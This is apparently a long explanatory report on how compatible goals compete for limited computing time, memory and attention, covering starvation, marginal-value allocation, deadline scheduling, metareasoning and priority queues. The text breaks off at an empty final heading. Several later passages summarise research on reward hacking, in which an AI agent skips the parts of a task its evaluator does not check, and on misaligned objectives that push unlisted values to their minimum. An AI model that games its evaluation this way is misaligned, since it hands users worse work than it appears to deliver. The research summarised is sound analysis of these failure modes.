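# How compatible goals compete for limited computation, and how one goal can starve another

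## How goals that do not conflict can still compete

An agent with several goals can fail at some of them even though no goal contradicts another. A person, robot or computer program has limited time, memory and attention, and whatever goes to one goal is not available for the others.

Suppose a software assistant has ten minutes of computing time each hour and three harmless duties. Sorting the incoming mail takes six minutes, checking the backups takes three, and updating a shared calendar takes two. The assistant can do any two of these, since even the longest pair takes only nine minutes, but all three take eleven. The duties themselves do not conflict, and with one more minute an hour the assistant could do them all.

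A *goal* is a state of affairs or standing requirement that an agent works to bring about or keep. Goals are *compatible* if the agent could meet them all with enough resources, and *conflicting* if no amount of resources would be enough, as with keeping the same door both open and shut. The assistant's duties are compatible but in *resource competition*, meaning that resources spent on one leave less for another. Their *load*, the share of the available time they require, is 110 percent.

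The condition is easy to write down, and Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla (2020), in *Resolving Resource Incompatibilities in Intelligent Agents*, did so for software agents. They first discard any goal that the agent could not afford even on its own. Then, for each resource $r$, they add up what the remaining goals need. A set of goals $G$ is in trouble when

$$\sum_{g \in G} \mathrm{need}(g, r) > \mathrm{available}(r).$$

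Their example is a cleaning robot with 50 units of energy, which needs 20 to pick up a piece of trash and 40 to help another robot with a bigger piece. (They call such goals "incompatible". By the definitions above the robot's goals are compatible, because a larger battery would let it do both.)

The sum covers the whole set of goals. No two of the assistant's duties exceed the budget together, so an agent that checks its goals in pairs will not detect that all three do. An agent can also give up more goals than it needs to. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues propose one method for choosing among goals that turns every overloaded set into a network of pairwise clashes, in which the more valuable goal defeats the less valuable one. Given the three duties, with the mail ranked highest, that method would keep the mail and give up both of the others, leaving four minutes idle in which the assistant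 could have checked the backups. The researchers acknowledge this drawback and offer separate algorithms meant to deal with it.

### Three relations between goals

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, classifies the relations between goals in *The self-organization of goals*, a section of Wang's online textbook *A General Theory of Intelligence*.

- One goal can derive from another. An agent can rarely reach a complex goal in a single step, so it produces further goals as means. To sort the mail, the assistant must first download it.
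- Achieving one goal can make another easier or harder, by creating or destroying something that the other depends on. The sorted mail may contain the invitations that the calendar needs.
- Two goals can share no content at all and still draw on the same time and memory. Backups have nothing to do with calendars, yet a slow backup check can leave the calendar out of date.

From here on, this report focuses on competition between goals that are unrelated in content, though this is hard to separate completely from the other relations between goals. Derived goals also need processing, so an agent that breaks its work into many subgoals puts more demands on the same budget. According to Wang, the system processes a subgoal independently of the goal that produced it, so the subgoal can take time from its own parent. Wang concludes that "the processing of a goal can seldom be studied in isolation".

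Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006) made a similar distinction between conflict and competition. They call two goals terminally incompatible when both cannot be true in the same world, and instrumentally incompatible when the agent cannot achieve both at once because they need the same resources. Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and colleagues (2020), in *An Argumentation-Based Approach for Identifying and Dealing with Incompatibilities among Procedural Goals*, illustrate both with a cleaning robot named BOB. When BOB has enough battery to clean only one of two dirty squares, its goals compete. When BOB has a faulty antenna, cleaning a square and going to the workshop are terminally incompatible, because it has to be operating to clean and has to stop operating to go to the workshop.

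Whether two goals conflict can depend on their deadlines. In the antenna example, the goals conflict in the strict sense only if BOB has to clean the square during the repair. If BOB can get the repair first and clean the square afterwards, they only compete for time.

### What the goals compete for

*A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* (Winikoff, 2011) separates reusable resources, such as a communication channel, from consumable ones, such as fuel or money. If two goals need the same channel, the agent can schedule them one after the other. If they need the same fuel, scheduling does not help, and the agent may have to commit to only some of its goals.

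The assistant can reuse a processor, but it can't get back a minute of processor time it has used or save an idle minute for later.

A goal takes up memory only while its data are stored there, and the space can then be reused. Once memory is full, the agent has to delete something to make room, and if it deletes its working notes for a goal, it may have to start work on that goal again. It can also delete the goal itself. NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), which Wang designed to work with too little time and memory, constantly removes goals with low *priority*, the number or rank that determines which goal a system processes first or most often.

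Language models have a further limit, the *context window*, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, compares it to a limited working memory. When one agent works on several goals, the instructions, notes and tool results for all of them may have to share the same window. The agent can free space by summarising or deleting old text, but a summary may leave out a detail needed for a waiting goal. Work on that goal can therefore suffer even when there is processor time to spare.

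Goals can also compete for the attention of the planner, the part of an agent that decides what to do next. If the planner considers one goal at a time, adding processors elsewhere does little for the goals still waiting. Wang (2012) makes the related point in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* that a system with limited computation cannot take all of its goals into account in each decision. A goal can therefore prompt no action of its own and also have no influence on the actions the agent takes for other goals.

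### Neglected, starved and dropped goals

*Neglect* occurs when an agent still holds a goal but gives it too little processing to make progress on it. Neglect is temporary if the agent gives the goal enough processing later and permanent if it never does.

Which of these happens to the assistant depends on how it divides its ten minutes. Suppose it always does the mail first, then the backups, then the calendar. That leaves one minute for the calendar, which needs two. If the calendar program has to start afresh every hour, it never finishes. This is *starvation*, neglect that continues because other goals keep taking the resource. If the program can save half-finished work, it finishes every second hour, and the calendar is merely late. The assistant could also skip a different duty each hour, so that each duty misses one hour in three. Over three hours, this rotation and the strict ranking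 without saved work both complete six duties, but under the ranking all three missed duties are calendar updates.

The word "starvation" comes from operating systems, the software that shares a computer's processor among its programs. Won's lecture slides, *Scheduling The Multi level Feedback queue*, describe a scheduler that keeps short interactive jobs at the highest priority. If there are too many of these jobs, long-running jobs never get processor time.

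A starved goal is different from one that the agent has given up. *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, by Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, describes in detail how agents programmed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) give up goals. In their scheme, a goal is pending, waiting, active or suspended until the agent drops it, which means halting all work on it and discarding it. Their running example is a team of robots searching for survivors of an air crash. One robot, Alpha, suspends its search to help carry a survivor and resumes it afterwards. Later, Alpha sets out to help a second robot, learns on the way that the survivor is already at the base, and abandons that goal because it is no longer needed.

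The four states do not include neglect. An active goal with a plan attached can still get no processor time, and Thangarajah and colleagues explicitly do not address how to prioritise goals. A goal can be inactive without being neglected. Alpha also has a standing goal of keeping its battery charged, which requires no action while the charge is high. Alpha would be neglecting that goal if it stopped checking the battery.

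A suspended goal can starve without any further decision. In Winikoff's framework, an agent that is short of resources suspends goals one at a time until the rest fit, and reactivates a goal once there is room for it. The assistant would suspend one of its duties. But if the other two recur every hour, adding the suspended duty back always brings the total to eleven minutes, which is too much, so the duty never gets done.

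Designs differ in what happens to a goal while it waits. *Creating Complex Goals*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes motivation in infants as a set of needs that grow stronger when unmet, as the need to explore does while a caregiver holds the infant. A need like that will probably regain priority eventually. A low-priority goal in NARS may instead disappear, although Wang notes that some such goals come up again later.

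### Why unlimited computation would remove the problem

The classical theory of rational choice ignores the time that thinking takes. It describes an agent that knows all its options, foresees their consequences and can always work out which is best. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing this ideal with *bounded rationality*, meaning behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's example of what the classical theory requires, in which a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would be obliged to calculate it, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Wang's *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011) argues that minor revisions cannot repair models that assume sufficient knowledge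 and resources, and that researchers have to build new ones from the start.

An agent with unlimited computation would not have the assistant's problem, because it would finish all three duties at once and have no reason to rank them. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility. No such agent exists for any non-trivial environment, the paper notes, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. Unlimited computation would remove only the competition for processing. The agent still could not hold a door both open and shut, and a robot with 50 units of energy still could not spend 60.

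A real agent cannot avoid this competition by thinking harder about how to divide its time, because that thinking uses the same limited time. If the assistant spends two of its ten minutes deciding what to do, it can no longer do both the mail and the backups. Russell and Subramanian observe that choosing which computations to run is often harder than the problem those computations were meant to solve. They propose a different standard, *bounded optimality*, which a program meets if it does best on a given machine in a given environment, even if not every action it takes is the best one. Foster extends the point to present-day AI agents, which have to decide how much computation, money and human attention to use on a decision, and how much risk to accept.

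### What kinds of evidence there are

The definition of compatible goals suggests a test, which is to give the agent more of the scarce resource, change nothing else, and see whether the neglected goal recovers. If it recovers, the goals were competing. Otherwise, the goals may conflict, the agent may lack the skill, or the extra supply may have gone to another goal.

Mathematical results can establish that an agent will never serve a goal, which a finite record cannot do because the agent might still serve it later. Mathematical analysis also covers tasks that can be done more or less well, unlike the assistant's all-or-nothing duties. It describes these tasks using a *performance profile*, a curve showing how good a result is after each amount of computing time, and *marginal value*, the gain from giving a goal one more unit of a resource. The results hold only for agents that meet the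 assumptions. Agent designs and simulations show that a particular mechanism is enough to produce neglect, but they do so in a world that the designer also built.

Experiments on people can test causes by varying the number of goals or the time available, but nobody can directly measure how much attention a person gave each goal. With language models, experimenters can set the exact number of tasks and repeat trials freely, but a model may still skip a task because it misread it, not because other tasks crowded it out. Records of AI agents on long tasks are closest to ordinary use, but many causes operate in them at once. When an agent leaves a duty undone, it can be hard to tell whether other goals starved that duty, the agent dropped it, or the agent never understood it.

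## What follows from dividing a fixed budget among goals

The software assistant of the previous section could either complete a duty or fail at it. With most work, though, an agent can do a better or worse job, and it then has to decide how much time to give each goal. Write $v_i(t_i)$ for the value of spending $t_i$ minutes on goal $i$, and $T$ for the total time. The agent's problem is to

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_i v_i(t_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i t_i = T,\quad t_i \ge 0.$$

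Each $v_i$ is a performance profile measured in units of value, and its slope $v_i'(t_i)$ is the goal's marginal value. We assume for now that returns diminish, so each extra minute on a goal adds less value than the minute before.

### Equal marginal values

Suppose the assistant spends some time on the mail and some on the backups, and one more second would be worth more for the mail. Then moving a second from the backups to the mail raises the total, so the original division was not the best one. In the best division no such move helps, which means that every goal that gets any time has the same marginal value, $\mu$. A goal that gets no time has no second to give up, so the only requirement is that its first moment is worth no more than $\mu$:

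$$v_i'(t_i)=\mu \ \text{ if } t_i>0,\qquad\qquad v_i'(0)\le\mu \ \text{ if } t_i=0.$$

If $t$ minutes of work are worth $10\ln(1+t)$ on the mail, $4\ln(1+t)$ on the backups and $\ln(1+t)$ on the calendar, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, then the marginal values are $10/(1+t)$, $4/(1+t)$ and $1/(1+t)$. If the assistant has ten minutes and serves only the mail and the backups, it needs $10/(1+t_1)=4/(1+t_2)$ and $t_1+t_2=10$. The mail then gets about 7.57 minutes and the backups 2.43, and both have a marginal value of $\mu\approx1.17$ per minute. The calendar gets nothing because its marginal value is at most 1 per minute, which is less than $\mu$.

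A larger budget lowers $\mu$. While the assistant serves two goals, $\mu=14/(T+2)$, which falls to 1 when $T=12$. The calendar gets a share once the budget exceeds 12 minutes, but with 20 minutes it gets only about half a minute.

Whether a goal gets any time depends on how steeply its curve rises at the start. If the duties were worth $10\sqrt t$, $4\sqrt t$ and $\sqrt t$, the first instant on each would have infinite marginal value, and the calendar would get about five seconds of the ten minutes. Jiacheng Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, call this the Inada condition and note that without it, there may be parts of a task that an AI agent "entirely abandons". Five seconds may not be enough to open the calendar file, so in practice getting a little time can look the same as getting none.

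A goal that should get no time when the budget is small can be due most of it when the budget is large. Zilberstein, in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (1994), divides a fixed time between two algorithms, such as diagnosis and treatment in an automated repair system, by setting the slopes of their quality curves equal. Each algorithm's quality follows $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is its rate of improvement. With rates of 1 and 0.1 per minute, the slow algorithm should get no time until the total exceeds about 2.3 minutes. If the total is 20 minutes, the slow algorithm should get about 16, because the fast one can barely improve after its first 4.

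Researchers use the same rule to divide computation among questions put to a language model. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the budget is a number of attempts, and a question counts as solved if any attempt is right. If the model solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt and has already made $k$ attempts, one more adds $p(1-p)^k$ to the expected number of solved questions. In this version, each new attempt goes to the question for which this gain is largest. With ten attempts and three questions whose success probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the rule assigns four, six and zero attempts respectively. The hardest question would not get an attempt until the twenty-ninth.

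### Goals without limit

In the assistant's case, two more minutes were enough to bring the calendar to the point where it was about to receive time, but a larger budget does not always do this. Suppose the assistant takes on a fourth goal, collecting articles that its user might like. Each minute spent on this is worth 1.2, however many minutes the assistant spends. Now $\mu$ can never fall below 1.2, since the assistant could always collect more articles instead. The first moment spent on the calendar is still worth only 1 per minute, so the calendar gets no time however large the budget is.

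| Goals held | Total minutes | Mail | Backups | Calendar | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 | 7.57 | 2.43 | 0 | – |
| Three | 20 | 14.33 | 5.13 | 0.53 | – |
| Four | 10 | 7.33 | 2.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Four | 20 | 7.33 | 2.33 | 0 | 10.33 |

With a thousand minutes, the assistant would spend 990 on articles and still none on the calendar. So more computation does not always end the neglect of a goal, even when all the goals are compatible in the ordinary sense. It would help the calendar if, past some point, further articles were worth less than 1 per minute.

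*Strict ranking* can have the same effect without any unlimited value. An agent that ranks its goals strictly prefers any gain in the top goal, however small, to any gain in the others. The other goals still get time if the agent can finish the top one within its budget. But suppose the assistant's top goal is to be certain that the backups are intact. There is a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault, and each minute of checking halves the chance that one remains. After ten minutes the chance is about one in 10,000, and an eleventh minute would halve it again. The assistant will therefore spend its whole budget on checking, however large, and never open the mail.

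The returns to checking diminish very quickly here, but an assistant that strictly ranks its goals can't take that into account. Weighing the goals against each other or setting a cut-off would fix this. If the designer decides that one chance in a thousand is good enough, the assistant can move on after seven minutes.

### All-or-nothing goals

The equal-marginal-value rule depends on diminishing returns, but some goals yield nothing until they are complete. Suppose an agent has ten minutes and two goals that take six minutes each. An equal split gives each goal five minutes and achieves neither, while neglecting one leaves enough time to achieve the other. *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire* (Shperberg, Coles and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar case, in which a planner has two half-made plans that need five minutes each and both expire in six, and recommends putting all the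 effort into one of them.

A larger budget can also cause neglect. In an example from Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, a newspaper company has a few hours of computing time overnight to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it does best to spend all six on the third city, which saves 4 units. The extra hour makes the company drop two goals it was serving. This complicates the test of adding resources and watching whether a neglected goal recovers, because the added resources can change which goals are worth serving.

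Conitzer and Sandholm prove that finding the best division is NP-complete, even if the agent can predict perfectly how much each problem will improve with time. That means nobody knows an algorithm for it whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If every profile has diminishing returns, the problem becomes easy again, but they point out that real algorithms often have a set-up phase with no improvement at first. (Their proof leaves room for methods that work well when the numbers are small. An assistant with three duties and ten minutes could just try every division into whole minutes.)

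### Deadlines

Goals usually have different deadlines, so an agent has to decide when to think about each goal and for how long. Researchers call this problem *deliberation scheduling*. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) illustrates it with a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects appear from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an object's image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but several objects may need analysing at once.

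Their solution uses *anytime algorithms*, which give an answer whenever the robot interrupts them. When extra computing time brings diminishing returns, the procedure works backwards from the last deadline.

1. Take the stretch of time between the last deadline and the one before it. Only one goal can still use that time, so it gets all of it.
2. Go back to the previous stretch, in which two goals are still open. Cut it into short slices, and give each slice to the goal with the steeper slope, counting the time that each has already received.
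3. Repeat this for each earlier stretch, with one more goal open each time, until the present.
4. Add up each goal's slices and run the goals in order of their deadlines. (This last step is in the version that Shperberg and colleagues describe.)

In the original example, the assistant's mail is due at minute 8, the backups at minute 9 and the calendar at minute 10. If the time is divided into one-minute slices, the last minute goes to the calendar, since nothing else can use it. The ninth minute goes to the backups, which have a slope of 4, while the calendar's slope is only one half because it already has a minute. Of the remaining eight minutes, seven go to the mail and one to the backups. In total, the mail gets 7 minutes, the backups 2 and the calendar 1.

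The calendar got nothing under a common deadline, but now it can have a minute that the more valuable goals can't use. An agent that worked forwards from the present, always taking the steepest slope and ignoring the deadlines, would have done worse. It would have spent two of the first eight minutes on backups that could have waited until after the mail was due, and ended up with 6 minutes for mail, 3 for backups and 1 for the calendar.

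Dean and Boddy assume that the values of the goals add up, that switching between goals takes no time, that longer thinking never makes an answer worse, and that the robot can act instantly once it has decided. They warn that dropping the last assumption can make the problem arbitrarily complex. The robot also has to redo its schedule whenever it predicts a new event, and the new event can take time set aside for an older goal.

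Later work deals with options that expire while the agent is still planning. Shperberg and colleagues consider a planner that has several candidate plans for one goal, each with an uncertain deadline, and needs only one plan to succeed. They show that finding the best schedule is again NP-hard, and propose a rule that takes little computation and favours plans with an early deadline or a high chance of success per unit of time. Averaged over their simulations, the rule succeeded 77 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for giving plans equal turns and 38 percent for picking plans at random. Equal turns did worst when there were many candidates. In one setting with 100 plans and known deadlines, equal turns had a success rate of 0.00 and the rule 1.00. They reported results only for the best settings they had tried for each method, and in those settings the rule's separate weight for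 early deadlines was zero.

*Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that can start acting before its plan is complete, as a cook might put water on to boil before deciding on the whole meal. Acting early helped on problems from a robot logistics competition, but the advantage shrank as the simulated processor got faster. A robot that acts early also risks committing itself to the wrong first step.

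A deadline also affects how researchers should measure the value of extra thinking. *Late but Valuable* (2026), a study of language models with deadlines between 2.1 and 60 seconds, compares two estimates. One multiplies the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of all valid answers, and the other pairs each answer's value with its own arrival time. If the best answers are the slowest, the first estimate will be too high.

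### The cost of working out the division

Dean and Boddy leave the time spent on scheduling out of their calculations because they consider it negligible when there are few events. Research on *metareasoning*, or reasoning about what to think about and for how long, tries to include it. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation in the usual way, as the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus a penalty for the computing used. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

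Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, work out a simple case. The answer's quality after $t$ seconds is $1-e^{-kt}$, each second of delay costs $c$, and finding the best stopping time itself takes a constant $t_{mm}$. The net value is

$$u(t) = 1-e^{-kt}-c\,(t+t_{mm}),$$

and it is highest when the marginal gain $ke^{-kt}$ equals the marginal cost $c$, which gives $t^*=-\ln(c/k)/k$. With $k=0.1$, $c=0.04$ and a hundredth of a second for the analysis, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds and can expect a net value of 0.23. If the cost of delay doubles, it should think for 2.23 seconds and can expect only 0.02. At a cost of 0.1 or more it should not think at all. For an agent with several goals, $c$ is in effect the $\mu$ of the earlier rule, because the cost of a second on one goal is what that second would have been worth elsewhere.

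*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) raises a well-known objection to all this, arguing that metareasoning leads to an infinite regress because if thinking uses resources that the agent must weigh, so does the weighing, and so does any attempt to control the weighing.

Researchers have several ways to stop the regress. Horvitz and Breese use a formula solved in advance, which takes a small, fixed time to apply. Russell and Subramanian go further. Because bounded optimality is a standard for the whole program, the designer can do much of the metareasoning in advance, and the program needs only a quick estimate of what each computation is worth. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) makes the more modest point that an adaptive scheduler is worth having only if it improves results after its own overhead, and that a fixed procedure is sometimes the best policy. It also predicts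 that faster models will remove the problem for some combinations of task and deadline, but not all.

I think these replies deal with the regress, but they no longer guarantee an optimal division. Working out the division in advance also requires the designer to know roughly which goals will turn up.

A rule that takes little computation can even cause neglect by itself. Coles and colleagues let their planner carry out an action early only after it has searched a minimum number of the plans that begin with that action. The search tends to concentrate on a few options, so the planner might never consider an action that looked better than all of them. They had to add a second rule that directs the search towards such actions.

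### Goals left out of the objective

So far, every goal has been part of the sum the agent maximises. Several theorems concern goals that matter to somebody but are missing from the objective or the reward that guides the agent. If the agent does not hold such a goal, failing to pursue it is not strictly neglect, but the result can look the same from outside.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a building contractor who divides attention between punctuality, which the homeowner can measure, and courtesy and care over details, which the homeowner can't. The contractor finds both equally tiring per hour and is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus. The job is worthless to the homeowner if the contractor takes no care. Under these assumptions, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality.

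The proof is short. Under any bonus, however small, an hour spent on punctuality earns something extra and an hour spent on care earns nothing. Both cost the contractor the same effort, so the contractor puts every hour into punctuality and the job is worthless. Under a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the hours as the homeowner asks. (A penalty for punctuality would make the contractor give up on punctuality and work fewer hours.)

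Much of this depends on the two kinds of effort being perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that if doing one task makes the other easier for the agent, there is more reason to reward the measured task. Another remedy is to give one person the easily measured tasks and another person the rest, so that the tasks no longer draw on the same person's attention.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) replaces the contractor with a robot that changes the state of the world. A person cares about $L$ attributes of that state, but the robot's objective includes only $J<L$ of them. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, raising one attribute requires lowering another. The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise the robot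 could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

In one example, a system that recommends content affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. A person values the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can go below zero, the best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement will raise those two to about 7.1 and reduce the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

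That loss is limited because the attributes cannot fall below zero. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Without such conditions, the harm may be small or absent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the first theorem's outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since an attribute can also be at its minimum in the best state.

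One remedy the paper considers is for the robot to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, but that is hard if nobody has listed them. Another is for the person to keep revising the objective so that it always includes the attributes with the highest marginal value per unit of resource. This improves the outcome as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the objective instead pairs the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value, and the robot holds everything else constant, the process converges on the best state, where all the marginal values are equal.

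Wang and Huang apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea to AI agents whose evaluators check only some aspects of quality. In their model, the agent gives partial weight to the unchecked aspects. Suppose an agent has five minutes to divide between two aspects, and spending $t$ minutes on either is worth $4\ln(1+t)$. The best division is 2.5 minutes each. If half of the agent's motivation comes from an evaluation that covers only the first aspect, the weights become 4 and 2, and the agent spends 1.33 minutes on the second aspect. If nine tenths of its motivation comes from that evaluation, it spends no time on the second aspect.

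Wang and Huang's claim that this distortion is inevitable follows almost directly from their assumption that evaluation shifts the agent's weights, and they leave testing their quantitative predictions to future work. They also acknowledge that effort on a checked aspect can improve an unchecked one; for example, careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

### When neglect is the best use of the budget

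If the assistant's values are right, it should neglect the calendar. Its division of the ten minutes is worth 26.4 in total, compared with 22.0 for an equal split among the three duties. Moving one minute to the calendar would gain 0.69 there but lose 1.22 on the mail and the backups, so the total would fall.

There is some evidence that real workloads are like this. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates the best division of attempts among mathematics questions for language models, given full knowledge of how each question responds to more attempts. Even with the largest budget, 63 to 69 percent of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, should get only the minimum of one attempt. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the figure is 91 to 92 percent at every budget. Most of these questions are either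 so easy that one attempt is enough or so hard that more attempts don't help. (Every question still gets one attempt, which is more than the calendar gets.)

The argument holds only if the values are known and comparable, meaning that a unit of mail and a unit of calendar are on the same scale. The result can be sensitive to that scale. If the calendar were worth $2\ln(1+t)$ instead of $\ln(1+t)$, it would get about 37 seconds instead of nothing. Somebody has to choose that number, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. The values also have to stay the same over time, but updating a calendar may matter more when it is a month out of date than when it is an hour out of date.

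Mistakes about value are harder to correct for a neglected goal than for the others. Suppose the calendar is really worth $4\ln(1+t)$, as much as the backups, but the assistant believes it is worth a quarter of that. The best division would give the calendar almost two minutes, and the assistant loses about 1.8 units of value by giving it none. It might have noticed the mistake if it had worked on the calendar, but at zero minutes it collects no evidence. A minute on a neglected goal can therefore be worth spending for the information alone. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) treats the division of attempts among questions as this kind of problem, in which the agent has to learn how hard each question is as it goes. Pei Wang, whose NARS has to work without knowing such values in advance, rejects the idea of optimising the division altogether.

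## When a waiting goal is delayed and when it is never served

In the previous section, the agent mostly divided one budget once, but a standing goal keeps producing jobs. The assistant never finishes the mail, for example, because more arrives. Each job waits until the agent gets to it, and whether the wait ends depends on how fast jobs arrive, how long they take and which one the agent does next.

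### When an agent can keep up

If jobs for goal $i$ arrive at an average rate of $\lambda_i$ per minute and take $s_i$ minutes each on average, the goal's load is $\rho_i=\lambda_i s_i$. The agent can keep up in the long run only if the total load stays below one:

$$\rho=\sum_i\rho_i<1.$$

When the load $\rho$ is above one, the backlog grows by $\rho-1$ minutes of work every minute. The order in which the agent takes the jobs determines which goals fall behind, but no order gets rid of the backlog. A load of exactly one is manageable only if the jobs arrive on a perfect timetable. If they arrive at random, the agent sometimes has nothing to do, and it can't use that idle time later when many jobs arrive at once.

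Herbert Simon's *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) applies a similar condition to living things. It describes an organism that can do only one thing at a time and puts off a new need until it has dealt with the current one. This works for any number of needs, provided that the time they take is on average "a small fraction of the total time available". Simon had already discussed such an organism in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956).

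The load has to be "a small fraction", not just "below one", because an organism with a load of 0.95 would eventually have time to drink but might die of thirst before then. Simon adds that the organism has to feel a need early enough to meet it. Hunger, for instance, has to begin while the body still has enough food stored to last through the search for more.

The condition also assumes that each job ends. The assistant that wanted to be certain about its backups could keep checking them forever, so that goal alone would have a load of one. Simon lists four ways for a program to stop working on a goal: it achieves the goal, it gets a result that is good enough, it uses up a set amount of time ("impatience"), or it has tried its methods without success ("discouragement"). An agent needs at least one of the last three for any goal it can't finish.

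### The average wait under strict priority

Suppose an agent has important jobs and less important ones, and always does the important ones first. Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, worked out how long each kind of job waits on average. The jobs arrive at random, and the agent finishes the job it is on before choosing the next. If $\rho_H$ is the load of the high-priority jobs and $\rho_L$ that of the low-priority jobs, the average waits are

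$$W_H=\frac{W_0}{1-\rho_H},\qquad\qquad W_L=\frac{W_0}{(1-\rho_H)(1-\rho_H-\rho_L)}.$$

$W_0$ is the average time until the agent finishes whatever it is doing when the new job arrives. It equals $\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i E[S_i^2]$, where $S_i$ is the length of a job and $E$ is the average. Because the lengths are squared, a few very long jobs can make every job wait longer.

The rest of the formula comes from adding up what a low-priority job has to wait for:

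$$W_L=W_0+\rho_H W_H+\rho_L W_L+\rho_H W_L.$$

A low-priority job waits for the job in progress, the high-priority jobs already in line, which amount to $\rho_H W_H$ minutes of work, and the low-priority jobs already in line, which amount to $\rho_L W_L$. The last term is for high-priority jobs that arrive during the wait and go straight to the front. Solving for $W_L$ gives Cobham's result.

If jobs average one minute and their lengths are exponentially distributed (many short jobs and a few long ones), $W_0$ in minutes equals the total load. With a high-priority load of 0.6 and a low-priority load of 0.3, $W_0$ is 0.9 minutes. High-priority jobs then wait an average of $0.9/0.4=2.25$ minutes, and low-priority jobs wait an average of $0.9/(0.4\times0.1)=22.5$ minutes. Of those 22.5 minutes, 13.5 are spent waiting for high-priority jobs that arrived later.

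If the agent took the jobs in order of arrival, every job would wait nine minutes on average. Under strict priority the average over all jobs is still nine minutes, because two thirds of them wait 2.25 minutes on average and one third wait 22.5. When both kinds of job are equally long, priority shifts waiting from one goal to the other without reducing the total.

A small increase in high-priority work can greatly delay the low-priority goal. Raising the high-priority load from 0.6 to 0.65 lengthens the high-priority wait from 2.25 minutes to about 2.7, which the agent's owner might not notice. The low-priority wait grows from 22.5 minutes to about 54, mainly because the agent's spare time has halved, from 10 percent to 5.

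### Delay, growing backlog and starvation

| High-priority load | Low-priority load | Time left by high-priority jobs | Average high-priority wait | Average low-priority wait | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% | 2.25 min | 22.5 min | Delay |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | 35% | 2.7 min | 54 min | Delay |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 30% | 3.3 min | No finite average | Growing backlog |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 30% | 3.3 min | Keeps growing | Growing backlog |
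| 1.1 | 0.3 | 0% | Keeps growing | Never served in the end | Starvation |

As long as the total load is below one, a low-priority goal is only *delayed*. The agent gets to every job, and the average wait is finite, though it may be long.

A *growing backlog* begins when the total load reaches one but the high-priority load is still below one. If the high-priority load is 0.7 and the low-priority load is 0.3, low-priority jobs have no finite average wait, even though they get 30 percent of the agent's time. If the low-priority load rises to 0.5, they still get 30 percent but need 50. If the agent takes the oldest low-priority job first, it eventually reaches every one, but the waits keep growing. A job that arrives after three hours waits about two hours, and one that arrives after six hours waits about four. If the agent takes the newest first, it never does about two in five of the low-priority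 jobs.

*Starvation* of the whole goal requires the high-priority load to reach one by itself. (At exactly one, random arrivals still leave occasional gaps, but these become so rare that the low-priority share of the time shrinks to zero. Above one, the gaps eventually stop altogether.)

The assistant's calendar is in the middle regime, because the mail and the backups leave it half the time it needs. It starved only in the version where unfinished work was lost, so an agent that can't save unfinished work may starve a goal at a load where the goal would otherwise only have fallen behind.

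Cobham at first stated that the formula also holds for a permanently overloaded agent, but withdrew this in *Priority Assignment* (1955) after John Danskin pointed out the mistake. With loads of 0.7 and 0.5, the formula would give a high-priority wait of 4 minutes instead of the correct figure of about 3.3, because it counts the agent as working 72 minutes in every hour.

### Barabási's to-do list

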